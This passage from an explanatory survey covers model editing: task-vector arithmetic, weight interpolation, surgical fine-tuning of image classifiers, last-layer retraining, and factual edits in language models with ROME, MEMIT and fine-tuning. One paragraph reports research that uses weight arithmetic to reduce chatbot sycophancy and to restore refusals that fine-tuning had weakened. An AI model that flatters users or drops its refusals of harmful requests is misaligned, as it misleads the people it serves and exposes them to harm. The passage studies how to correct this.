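Ilharco, who had led the work on PAINT, explored such operations with other colleagues in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They called the weight difference a task vector because it points from the original weights towards better performance on a task. Adding several task vectors gives one model several skills, as in parallel patching, and subtracting one removes a behaviour. For example, they reduced a language model's toxic output by fine-tuning a copy on toxic text and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original weights. Subtraction could also make a model forget a chosen task while keeping its performance on other tasks.

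The quadratic approximation that explains averaging also suggests why subtraction can work, even though it moves the weights to a point not reached in training. At α = −1, the loss on toxic text rises by three times as much as fine-tuning on that text would have lowered it, so the model becomes much worse at producing such text. Subtraction damages other abilities no more than that fine-tuning would have.

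By the same approximation, extrapolating past the fine-tuned model should usually make things worse. At α = 2, the target loss returns to its original value and the damage is four times what fine-tuning caused. Extrapolation can help only if training stopped before reaching the lowest target loss in that direction.

Whether adding or subtracting task vectors works depends on how the tasks relate to each other. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves, for simplified classification tasks, that addition works if the tasks are unrelated or aligned, and that subtraction works if the task to be forgotten is unrelated to the others or contradicts them. Subtracting a skill that other tasks rely on may therefore damage those tasks. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that task vectors don't behave entirely like ordinary vectors.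 Adding them works best if they are nearly perpendicular, and because networks are non-linear, the combination can behave in ways you wouldn't expect from either one alone.

A weight difference also contains more than the intended behaviour. A model fine-tuned on toxic comments from a web forum learns the forum's topics, spelling and short sentences along with its insults. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, from November 2025, Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger deal with this by fine-tuning two copies, one to show a behaviour and the other to show its opposite. They then use the difference between the two updates:

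(θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀) = θ₊ − θ₋

Changes that both copies share, such as a new writing style, cancel out. Fierro and Roger used this mainly against sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. They compared it with steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity while it runs. Editing the weights often worked better on new kinds of prompts before it began to harm general ability. When fine-tuning on another task had made the model more sycophantic or less likely to refuse harmful requests, editing the weights could also partly reverse this while keeping the gains on that task.

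### Stopping short or going further

Whether α should be below or above 1 seems to depend on how the model was trained. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the same roughly 50,000 mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their own solutions, and a program rewarded correct answers. The table shows three of the models' average accuracy, in per cent, on five mathematics tests and on seven tests of other abilities.

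| Model | Maths: original | Maths: supervised | Maths: reinforcement | Other: original | Other: supervised | Other: reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1 | 35.9 | 32.6 | 49.8 | 45.3 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9 | 41.8 | 36.9 | 45.5 | 42.6 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 47.3 | 45.4 | 51.4 | 48.5 | 52.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning taught these models more mathematics but cost them 3 to 4.5 points elsewhere, while reinforcement learning cost them nothing on average.

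Xu and colleagues then scaled each weight difference by nine values of α from 0 to 2, where 0 gives the original model and 1 the trained one. They looked for models that beat the trained one on both mathematics and the other tests. They found them at α between 0 and 1 for supervised updates and above 1 for reinforcement-learning updates. Raising α above 1 for supervised updates usually made mathematics worse and sped up forgetting.

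The same split appeared in student models, which generated their own solutions and were trained to match the word probabilities of a frozen teacher model from one of the earlier runs. The best points again lay between the endpoints when the teacher came from supervised fine-tuning, but beyond the student when it came from reinforcement learning. Whether a model trains on its own solutions therefore doesn't fully explain the split, since all the students did.

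One likely reason is that a model trained on worked solutions learns their habits as well as the mathematics. More than 99% of the training solutions began with "Okay" or "Alright". On Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning changed the model's word predictions about 2.8 times as much as reinforcement learning did on mathematics, but nearly 10 times as much on the other tests. Scaling back a supervised update therefore removes many unwanted changes. A reinforcement-learning update contains fewer of them, and enlarging it does less harm.

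That explains why going further was safe but not why it improved mathematics. The quadratic formula suggests that reinforcement learning had stopped short of its target's minimum. This is plausible, since the researchers ran it for one pass through the data at a tenth of the learning rate used for supervised training. They warn that the learning rate and training length can change the best α, so it won't necessarily be above 1 for reinforcement learning. They also ran each sweep on a single training run and picked the best α using the same tests. Four of the five mathematics tests have only 30 or 40 problems, so the general pattern across models is more trustworthy than any particular value of α.

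### A task on which averaging did poorly

The clearest negative result is from Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*. They used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, a navigation task on which it initially scored 3.5%. They then averaged the trained model with the original at nine values of α. The table shows percentage accuracy on navigation and two of the ten other tests: CountBenchQA (counting objects) and RealWorldQA (questions about everyday scenes).

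| α | Navigation (target) | CountBenchQA | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 82.5 | 58.4 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 82.3 | 57.4 |
| 0.4 | 19.9 | 82.1 | 51.2 |
| 0.5 | 55.3 | 78.6 | 38.3 |
| 0.6 | 71.5 | 74.1 | 57.6 |
| 0.8 | 65.6 | 72.5 | 59.1 |
| 1 | 78.7 | 71.3 | 59.2 |

No averaged model matched the trained model on navigation. Up to α = 0.4, they had hardly improved at the task, whereas CLIP had most of its improvement on handwritten digits by α = 0.25. At α = 0.5, accuracy on RealWorldQA was about 20 points lower than at either endpoint. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who chose α = 0.5 by default and checked only navigation and counting would have missed the drop.

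The researchers' own method did better than averaging. During reinforcement learning, they penalised the model for changing its word predictions on 1,280 sequences of random word-parts, which they call content-free anchors. The original model still makes predictions after these meaningless sequences, and preserving those predictions limits how far its behaviour can drift in general. The resulting model scored 87.0% on navigation, 15.5 points more than the best average. Its largest relative loss on any of the ten other tests was 3.5%, compared with 10.1% for the average at α = 0.6. The penalty made each training step about 11% slower.

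Averaging was still somewhat useful. The trained model's worst loss, on a test about scientific charts, was about 28% of its original score. Averaging at α = 0.6 cut the worst loss by almost two-thirds but lowered the navigation score by 7.2 points. Someone who has only the finished weights can apply averaging in minutes but can't add anchors to the training. On this evidence, anchors are the better choice for a developer who still controls the training, though the evidence on averaging comes from one small model and one task.

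Averaging may have failed here partly because only one endpoint could do the navigation task. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, where averaging improved both measures, both checkpoints had learned to solve the problems, so the averaged model had two versions of the skill to draw on. That can't be the only reason, because PAINT taught CLIP to judge the distance to a car even though CLIP started out no better than guessing. But CLIP only had to choose among four captions. If a model has to get 20 steps in a row right, a success rate of 80% per step gives a correct answer 1% of the time, 95% gives 36%, and 99% gives 82%. Steady improvement in the individual steps would then produce a sudden jump in the accuracy of the final answers, much like the one between α = 0.4 and 0.6.

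In both the navigation experiment and *OPDArena*, scaling back a reinforcement-learning update lowered performance on the target. The two studies differ on how much such updates damage other abilities. Xu and colleagues found almost no forgetting, but they averaged over seven tests, which can hide a large drop on one of them. When Kumar and colleagues trained the same small model on puzzles with one common method, its average over the ten other tests fell by only 0.7%, but its score on the worst-affected test fell by 24.8%. They also found that text-only models forget far less under reinforcement learning than models that handle images, which may explain much of the disagreement.

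## When does tuning one part of an image model beat tuning all of it?

Averaging scales back the changes that fine-tuning makes, whereas single-layer fine-tuning leaves most of the weights unchanged. Developers have long tuned only the last layer or the last few, to keep the general-purpose features that the earlier layers compute. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that tuning a different part of the model often works better. When they adapted a classifier to blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs, tuning only the first block worked better than tuning the last layer or the whole model.

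They call their method surgical fine-tuning. Let w₁ to wₙ be the weights of the network's n layers, and let S be the set of layers that may change. The method then solves

minimise L_target(w₁, …, wₙ) over the wᵢ with i in S

and keeps every other layer at its original weights. Ordinary fine-tuning puts all the layers in S, and last-layer tuning puts in only the last. Surgical fine-tuning also allows S to be an early or middle block.

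The original model here was trained on a large source dataset, and the developer has a small labelled target dataset from the new conditions. Lee and colleagues score each method by its accuracy on other images from those conditions.

### Seven distribution shifts

An input-level shift changes the pixels, as in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which add severe blur, noise, frost and other corruptions to ordinary photographs. A feature-level shift changes which subtypes make up a class. In Entity-30, for example, the model trains on some kinds of vegetable and later has to recognise others. Living-17 does the same with animals.

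An output-level shift changes how features relate to labels. CIFAR-Flip renumbers ten classes, so class 0 becomes class 9, class 1 becomes class 8 and so on. Waterbirds and CelebA have a misleading cue in their source data, where 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and very few of the blond people are men. The target data contain equal numbers of every combination of label and cue, so the cue no longer helps.

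The target datasets were small: 400 images each for Waterbirds and CelebA, 1,000 for CIFAR-10-C, 1,500 for Entity-30, and 5,000 for ImageNet-C, which is five per class. The models were ResNets with three or four blocks and a last layer. Lee and colleagues obtained these accuracies, in per cent:

| Test | Shift | Original | All weights tuned | Best single part tuned | Best part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
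| CIFAR-10-C | Input | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First block |
| ImageNet-C | Input | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First block |
| Living-17 | Feature | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | Middle block |
| Entity-30 | Feature | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle block |
| CIFAR-Flip | Output | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Last layer |
| Waterbirds | Output | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | Last layer |
| CelebA | Output | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Last layer |

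(The original models' scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are worse than guessing between two classes, so these two rows probably give accuracy on the worst-performing combination.)

Tuning one part beat tuning all the weights in every case, and the best part moved from the front of the network to the back as the shift moved from pixels to labels. But each result comes from three runs, and the gaps on Living-17 and Waterbirds are small enough to be chance. The gap on Living-17 was much larger for CLIP ViT-B/16, a transformer. Tuning the third of its four blocks gave 86.1% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for tuning all the weights and 72.6% for tuning only the last layer.

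Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage to the shortage of target data. If most layers already suit the new conditions, changing them on a few hundred images mainly increases the risk of overfitting. On CIFAR-10-C, tuning the first block helped even with one image per class, and its advantage over full tuning shrank as the number of images grew. With plenty of data, they expect tuning more of the network to work better.

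### Hospitals and satellite images

Lee and colleagues also tested two naturally occurring shifts, using Camelyon17, which contains medical images from several hospitals, and FMoW, which contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use. They trained CLIP models on images from some hospitals or regions, then tuned them on 100 images from a new hospital or 62 images from Africa.

These tests used two optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the basic method, and AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight. The embedding layer in the table is the first layer, which turns the image's tiles into vectors.

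| Part tuned | Camelyon17, ViT-B/16, SGD | Camelyon17, ViT-B/16, AdamW | FMoW, ViT-B/16, SGD | FMoW, ViT-B/16, AdamW | FMoW, ViT-L/14, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 96.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| All | 92.3 | 96.4 | 38.9 | 29.2 | 52.9 |
| Embedding layer | 95.6 | 96.9 | 36.0 | 41.8 | 50.1 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 95.0 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 51.6 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 96.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 52.4 |
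| Last layer | 90.1 | 96.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 52.3 |

With SGD, tuning the embedding layer worked best for the new hospital, and tuning the last three blocks worked best for Africa. Lee and colleagues suggest that hospitals differ mainly in lighting, which is close to an input-level shift, while regions differ in the shape and spacing of buildings. This explanation is plausible, but the results would have been hard to predict with confidence.

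AdamW mostly removed the advantage of tuning one part. On Camelyon17, the best part beat full tuning by only half a point, and on FMoW the larger model did best with all its weights tuned. The exception is the smaller model on FMoW, where full tuning was unstable and left the model 12.5 points worse than before tuning. On Camelyon17, the choice of optimiser mattered more than the choice of layer. The model trained with AdamW, without any images from the new hospital, scored 96.2% there, which is higher than any SGD model scored after tuning.

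### Adapting without labels

A model in use often meets new conditions without anyone to label the images. Lee and colleagues tested this case with MEMO, an existing method that adapts a model to one test image at a time. It makes 32 altered copies of the image, averages the model's predicted probabilities over them to get p̄, and changes the weights to reduce the entropy

−Σ p̄(y) log p̄(y)

where the sum runs over the classes y. The entropy is low when the model gives the same confident answer for all the copies. The developer can reset the weights after each image or let the changes accumulate.

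| Part tuned | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, accumulated | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | – | 46.5 | – |
| All | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |
| First layer | 69.0 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| First block (with the first layer on CIFAR-10-C) | 69.0 | 75.3 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |

Full tuning was best when the weights were reset each time. When changes accumulated, full tuning destroyed the ImageNet model, while tuning only the first block improved it by 2.5 points. A model can reduce the entropy by becoming confident in wrong answers, and with no labels to correct it, the errors build up. Freezing the later layers limits this buildup.

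The fall to 1.8% may exaggerate the danger. Lee and colleagues took their ImageNet-C settings from the original MEMO paper, which resets the weights after every image, and did not adjust them for letting changes accumulate. They also used only 2,000 test images. But *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar collapse with two other label-free methods. Adapting all the layers to a series of corruptions raised the error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 43.5% to about 89%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing.

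### Why the location of the change matters

Lee and colleagues explain their results with a network of two layers,

f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx)

where B holds the first layer's weights, v holds the last layer's, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. They assume that the original network fits the source data perfectly.

Suppose every input x becomes Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and the right answers stay the same. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ repairs the network exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. If instead the inputs stay the same and every right answer is multiplied by a number t, replacing v with tv repairs the network.

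Tuning the wrong layer can fail completely. Take a network with a single hidden unit, f(x) = v·max(0, bx), where b is the first layer's weight, v is the last layer's, both start at 1, and all inputs are positive. If a fault flips the sign of every input, the hidden unit gives 0 for all of them, so the output is 0 whatever the value of v. Changing b to −1 fixes this. If the right answers change sign instead, changing v to −1 works, but no value of b does, because the output is never negative when v = 1.

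These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them from a few examples. They also cover only some corruptions. A brightness change or a blur can have the form Ax, but pixelation destroys information, so it has no inverse. Random noise differs from picture to picture, so no fixed matrix describes it. Tuning the first layer still raised accuracy on noisy images from 51.6% to 68.1% in the label-free test, so the theory can't be the whole explanation.

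### How full tuning can lose with few examples

Full tuning can make every change that first-layer tuning can, so it is less obvious why it should ever do worse. Lee and colleagues prove that it can in a network without φ. Here is a small example of their argument, with three inputs:

f(x) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃)

The right answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃. In the source data x₃ is always 0, so the original weights v = 2 and b = (1, 1, 0) fit perfectly. The target dataset has two examples, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the right answer to both is 2.

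If only b can change, training raises b₃ to 1 and changes nothing else, which makes the network correct for every input. If v can change too, training raises both b₃ and v, and lowers b₁ to keep the first example correct. But b₂ stays the same, because neither example involves x₂. With very small steps, training ends at v ≈ 2.17, so the network answers 2.17 for (0, 1, 0), where it previously gave the correct answer of 2.

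The theorem generalises this example under strong assumptions. It assumes that the same linear rule gives the right answers before and after the shift, and that the hidden layer has a single unit. Half the target data come from the source distribution, and half lie in new directions at right angles to it. There are enough examples to cover the new directions but too few to cover the old ones. With high probability, first-layer tuning then reaches zero loss on the target distribution, while full tuning never does during training. This proves that full tuning can cause forgetting, but doesn't establish that the forgetting is large. In the example, the error is about 8% on one direction.

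### Damaging one part on purpose

In real shifts, nobody knows which layer is at fault, so Lee and colleagues deliberately damaged one part of a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to that part's weights. They then tuned each part in turn. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with one column for each damaged part.

| Part tuned | First block damaged | Second block damaged | Third block damaged | Last layer damaged |
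|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| All | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Tuning the damaged part restored accuracy to about 92% every time, and tuning an undamaged block usually did far worse. Tuning only the damaged part beat full tuning by 4.7 points when that part was the first block, but by only 0.1 to 0.7 points when it was any other part.

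When the last layer was damaged, tuning the third block worked as well as tuning the last layer. The third block can learn to produce vectors that the damaged layer classifies correctly. Tuning an undamaged part of a network can therefore correct its errors, which matters for claims about where language models store facts.

### Choosing the layer automatically

Trying every block takes one fine-tuning run per block. Lee and colleagues looked for a cheaper rule and got the best results from the relative gradient norm,

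‖g‖ / ‖w‖

where w is one set of weights in a layer and g is the gradient of the target loss with respect to it. A high value means that the target data call for a large change relative to the weights' size. The method, Auto-RGN, rescales these values to lie between 0 and 1 after each pass through the data and multiplies the learning rate by them. Layers with low values hardly change.

Auto-RGN identified the damaged block in the noise experiment and reached at least 92% in all four cases. On the seven real and constructed shifts, it matched or beat full tuning but gained only 0.8 points on average, while tuning the best single part gained 2.8. It came close to the best single part on corrupted images, with 81.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 51.2% on ImageNet-C. It did poorly when the last layer was the best part to tune. It scored the same as full tuning on Waterbirds and CelebA, and was 6.1 points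 behind last-layer tuning on CIFAR-Flip. A second rule, which freezes layers whose gradients vary too much between examples, scored only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip.

Choosing which block to tune is harder without labels. Sahoo and colleagues found that the best block depended on the loss as well as the shift. They tried two label-free losses on two ResNets and averaged accuracy over four image datasets. Auto-RGN beat full tuning in all four combinations of loss and network, but did worse than leaving the model unchanged in three of them.

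Their own method, GALA, measures how well a layer's next update u agrees with the distance D that the layer has already moved:

cos α = u·(u + D) / (‖u‖ ‖u + D‖)

For each image, GALA updates the layer with the highest value, or skips the image if all the values are too low. It periodically resets D so that a layer can change direction. In all four combinations, GALA beat the unadapted model, by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points, and full tuning, by an average of 4.8 to 6.1. The gains varied widely between collections, since much of the gain over full tuning came from avoiding damage.

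Research from 2026 supports tuning a subset of layers, though usually with smaller or less certain gains. *FORGE* (2026) adapts image models on microcontrollers without computing gradients. On CIFAR-10-C, adjusting all 21 layers recovered 18.4 points of accuracy, while adjusting only the best eight recovered 19.6. The developers ranked the layers on one set of corruptions and tested them on another. Five of the six most important layers were the same for both sets, so it may be possible to choose the layers before the model is used in new conditions.

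*ZOTTA* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a ViT-Base transformer. It grouped the vectors for 64 clean and 64 corrupted images at each layer. The groups tended to separate clean images from corrupted ones in the early layers but mixed them evenly in the deeper layers. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that corruption calls for changes near the input.

*Pre-PEFT Probing* (2026) examined the image encoders of two newer models that take both images and text, InternVL2-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Statistics of the weights before fine-tuning gave some indication of which layers would benefit most. Tuning a few of those layers was competitive with tuning more of the encoder. This is a weaker result than Lee and colleagues' claim that tuning one block beats tuning all of them.

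The tuned part can also be a set of parameters spread across the network. Transformers rescale their vectors at many points, and *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) cites several studies in which tuning only these scaling parameters worked as well as or better than broader tuning.

### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer tuning did best on Waterbirds and CelebA, and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) explain why in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. A model that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. It was right 73.8% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background, but its worst-class accuracy rose to 93.7% when they replaced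 the background with plain grey. Even a model trained only on pictures with matching backgrounds went from 38.4% to 94%.

The encoder therefore computed good features for the bird, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background features. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, replaces the last layer with a new one trained on a small dataset with equal numbers of images for each combination of bird and background. They repeat this on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

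| | Worst combination, before | Worst combination, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |

The average weights each combination by how common it is in the training data, so the average falls when the model stops using a cue that usually works. Whether the lower average is acceptable depends on how often the cue will fail in use. The results were close to those of Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs group labels for all the training data.

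A new last layer can only use the features the encoder provides. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to make an ImageNet model rely more on shape and less on texture by retraining its last layer on pictures with the texture removed. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of pictures the model classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a whole network trained on pictures with the texture removed. Retraining the last layer also lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%.

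Under large distribution shifts, the final layer's features may not be the best to build on. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the output of each layer of a ViT-B. Features from the last layers worked well on flowers and ordinary photographs, but features from the middle layers became more useful as the shift grew. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical images, retraining the last layer could improve performance on the worst-performing group but left the model susceptible to misleading cues.

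Much of the benefit of last-layer retraining may also come from the data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why the method seemed to help even with unbalanced data. They found no improvement over ordinary training when the new data had the same balance of groups as the old. Better balance greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, and some methods that appear not to need balanced data achieve it indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images the model gets wrong. Retraining the last layer on more of the same data is therefore unlikely to help much.

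### Rewriting a rule in one layer

All these methods learn from labelled images or from the model's own confidence. The method in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) instead changes how one layer responds to a concept. It adapts a technique that David Bau and colleagues used in 2020 to make an image generator draw trees in place of domes.

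The technique treats a layer with weights W as a memory that turns an input vector, the key k, into an output vector, the value Wk. To make the layer treat snow like road, one takes the key k* for a snowy road and the value u* for an ordinary one. For a purely linear layer, the edit is

W′ = W + (u* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C summarises the keys of other concepts. Multiplying by k* confirms that W′k* = u*. Any other key k changes the output in proportion to k*ᵀC⁻¹k, so the edit leaves a concept alone if its key is unrelated to that of snow in this sense. Real layers are non-linear, so Santurkar and colleagues find the edit by optimisation.

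One such example was a photograph of a police van with the road replaced by snow. Editing an ImageNet classifier with this example reduced its mistakes on real photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow. On 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, its accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three correct classifications.

They also corrected a CLIP model that classified household objects as iPods when someone attached a note reading "iPod" to them. They used one picture to make the model treat the word like a blank patch, which fixed all the errors in their test. This fix is narrower than PAINT's, which worked for many different words, but it needed one example instead of a large collection.

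Single-layer fine-tuning did much worse on the same examples and didn't improve accuracy on vehicles in snow. In a larger set of artificial tests, Santurkar and colleagues found that it corrected mistakes on the class used for training but usually caused more errors than it fixed on other classes. With three examples, their editing method often removed more than 20% of the errors on those other classes. Both methods changed only one layer, so that restriction alone didn't make corrections carry over to other classes. Matching the vectors for snow and road applies to any vehicle, while fine-tuning on the label "police van" doesn't train the model to treat snow differently under a fire engine.

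### What happens to the old abilities?

Lee and colleagues measured accuracy only under the new conditions, so their results don't show whether surgical fine-tuning protects retained tasks. It can't do so for some of the shifts they tested. For example, the model that got 93.8% of the flipped CIFAR labels right must get at least 93.8% of the original labels wrong, because no class keeps its number. In the two-layer theory, replacing B with BA⁻¹ makes the network right for corrupted inputs but generally wrong for clean ones. A developer who expects both clean and corrupted images needs a different repair or has to keep both models.

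Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested retention directly in *Edit at your own risk*. They combined the two main methods of correction by tuning single layers of CLIP ViT-L/14 on handwritten digits, house numbers or the distance to the nearest car, then interpolating between the original and tuned weights. As α increased, moving the weights toward the tuned model, accuracy on the target generally rose and accuracy on ImageNet fell, much as they do when all the weights are tuned.

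For digits and house numbers, tuning the whole model and interpolating gave better combinations of target and ImageNet accuracy than tuning any single layer. For the distance task, tuning one of the later layers was better. Earlier layers worked better than later ones for house numbers, so the best layer again depended on the task.

Single-layer tuning had more of an advantage on corrupted ImageNet pictures, which test whether the original ability is still robust. For all three tasks, Brown and colleagues found layers that kept more of this accuracy than full tuning did. With digits and house numbers, this was true only when α was close to 1, where full tuning does the most damage. Tuning other layers kept less accuracy than full tuning, even though it changed far fewer weights.

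## Can facts in a language model be corrected by tuning one layer?

A developer may want to change one fact in a language model, such as who holds a sporting record, and leave every other answer alone. Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example "Michael Jordan", "plays the sport of" and "basketball". A factual edit replaces the object. Tests often use a false new object, so that a model can't pass by giving the same answer it gave before the edit.

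Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, where Jordan's sport becomes baseball. Each of the three standard measures uses a different prompt:

| Measure | Prompt | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Michael Jordan plays the sport of | baseball |
| Generalisation | What is Michael Jordan's sport? | baseball |
| Locality | What sport does Kobe Bryant play? | basketball, as before |

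A model that has only memorised a sentence passes the first test but fails the second, and one that now answers "baseball" for every athlete passes both but fails the third.

Most experiments take their edits from two datasets. ZsRE consists of questions with reworded versions and tests locality with a random question about something else. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the other, COUNTERFACT. It contains 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, and tests locality on similar subjects that share the old answer, as Bryant does with Jordan. This test is harder because an edit is most likely to change the answers for similar subjects by mistake.

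### Limiting how far each weight can move

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt at this in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*. They trained BERT on a large set of facts until it got 50.5% of them right, then tried to change 32 of them by fine-tuning only the last of its 12 blocks. The model learned 82.5% of the changed facts, but its accuracy on all the others fell to 1.1%, even though the other 11 blocks were frozen.

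They got much better results by adding a limit:

minimise L(θ) on the changed facts, subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖∞ ≤ δ

Limiting the ‖·‖∞ norm to δ means that no single weight can change by more than δ. With this limit, the model learned 77.8% of the changed facts and still got 43.4% of the unchanged facts right. Tuning one block under this limit also worked better than tuning the whole network.

The method worked less well with more edits. With 512 changed facts, accuracy on the unchanged facts fell to 21.1% for the best of three blocks that Zhu and colleagues compared. As the number of edits grew, the best block to tune also changed from the last to the first.

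### ROME and MEMIT

Meng, Bau and colleagues replaced fine-tuning with a formula. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes one down-projection matrix W in a middle layer. It treats the matrix as a memory of keys and values, as David Bau and colleagues had done in an image generator in 2020, but calculates the update directly:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The key k* represents the subject, "Michael Jordan". It is the vector that enters the down-projection at the last token of the name, averaged over several texts that end with the name.

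The value v* represents the new fact. With the model's weights fixed, gradient descent searches for this value, an output vector that makes the model answer "baseball". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Michael Jordan is a" close to the original ones, to preserve its general description of him.

The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys k from other text, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia. The formula uses C to change the outputs for other text as little as possible. For example, suppose that keys have two components and that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first component is usually much larger than the second. If k* = (1, 1), the update changes the output for the key (1, 0) by only 1% of v* − Wk*, and the output for (0, 1) by 99%. Without C, both would change by 50%.

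ROME makes one edit at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues developed MEMIT to make thousands together. If the columns of K and V are the new keys and values, the update to one matrix is

Δ = (V − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where C now includes a factor that sets how much the old memories count. ROME forces its one new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8 in order. The first supplies a sixth of the desired change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last supplies the rest.

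### How fine-tuning got a poor reputation

Both papers used fine-tuning as a baseline. The table shows their results for GPT-J on COUNTERFACT, in per cent. An edit counts as successful here if the new answer is more probable than the old one. Locality requires the old answer to be more probable than the new one for similar subjects.

| Edits | Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
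| 0 | Original model | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| 1 | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| 1 | The same with a limit on each weight | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| 1 | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| 10,000 | Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| 10,000 | ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| 10,000 | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

For a single edit, fine-tuning without the limit also changed the answers for similar subjects, while fine-tuning with it learned little more than the exact wording. After 10,000 edits, the fine-tuned model was reliable by this measure but could no longer write normal text. Its score for variety of wording had fallen from 622 to 294.

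Fine-tuning did outperform ROME in one test, reaching 69.6% reliability on 10,000 ZsRE edits, compared with 21.0% for ROME and 96.7% for MEMIT. Meng and colleagues suggested that it beat ROME because it trained on all the edits together. Later researchers mostly overlooked this suggestion and continued to regard fine-tuning as a poor editing method. As late as April 2026, *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* reported that fine-tuning became much less reliable over 1,000 successive edits, and attributed this to overfitting.

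Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) had already challenged this view in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*. They made the same 10,000 COUNTERFACT edits to GPT-J and improved the training data step by step:

| Training | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences containing the edits | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
| Loss on the answer only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| Also copies with random text before the prompt | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
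| Also facts that should stay the same | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 |
| All of this, tuning only layers 3 to 5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 80.2 |

The random text taught the model to give the new answer in other contexts, and the unedited facts taught it when not to. With both, fine-tuning roughly matched MEMIT, and tuning three layers did better still. (The rows above the last used LoRA across the whole model, but on a smaller model LoRA made only a slight difference.)

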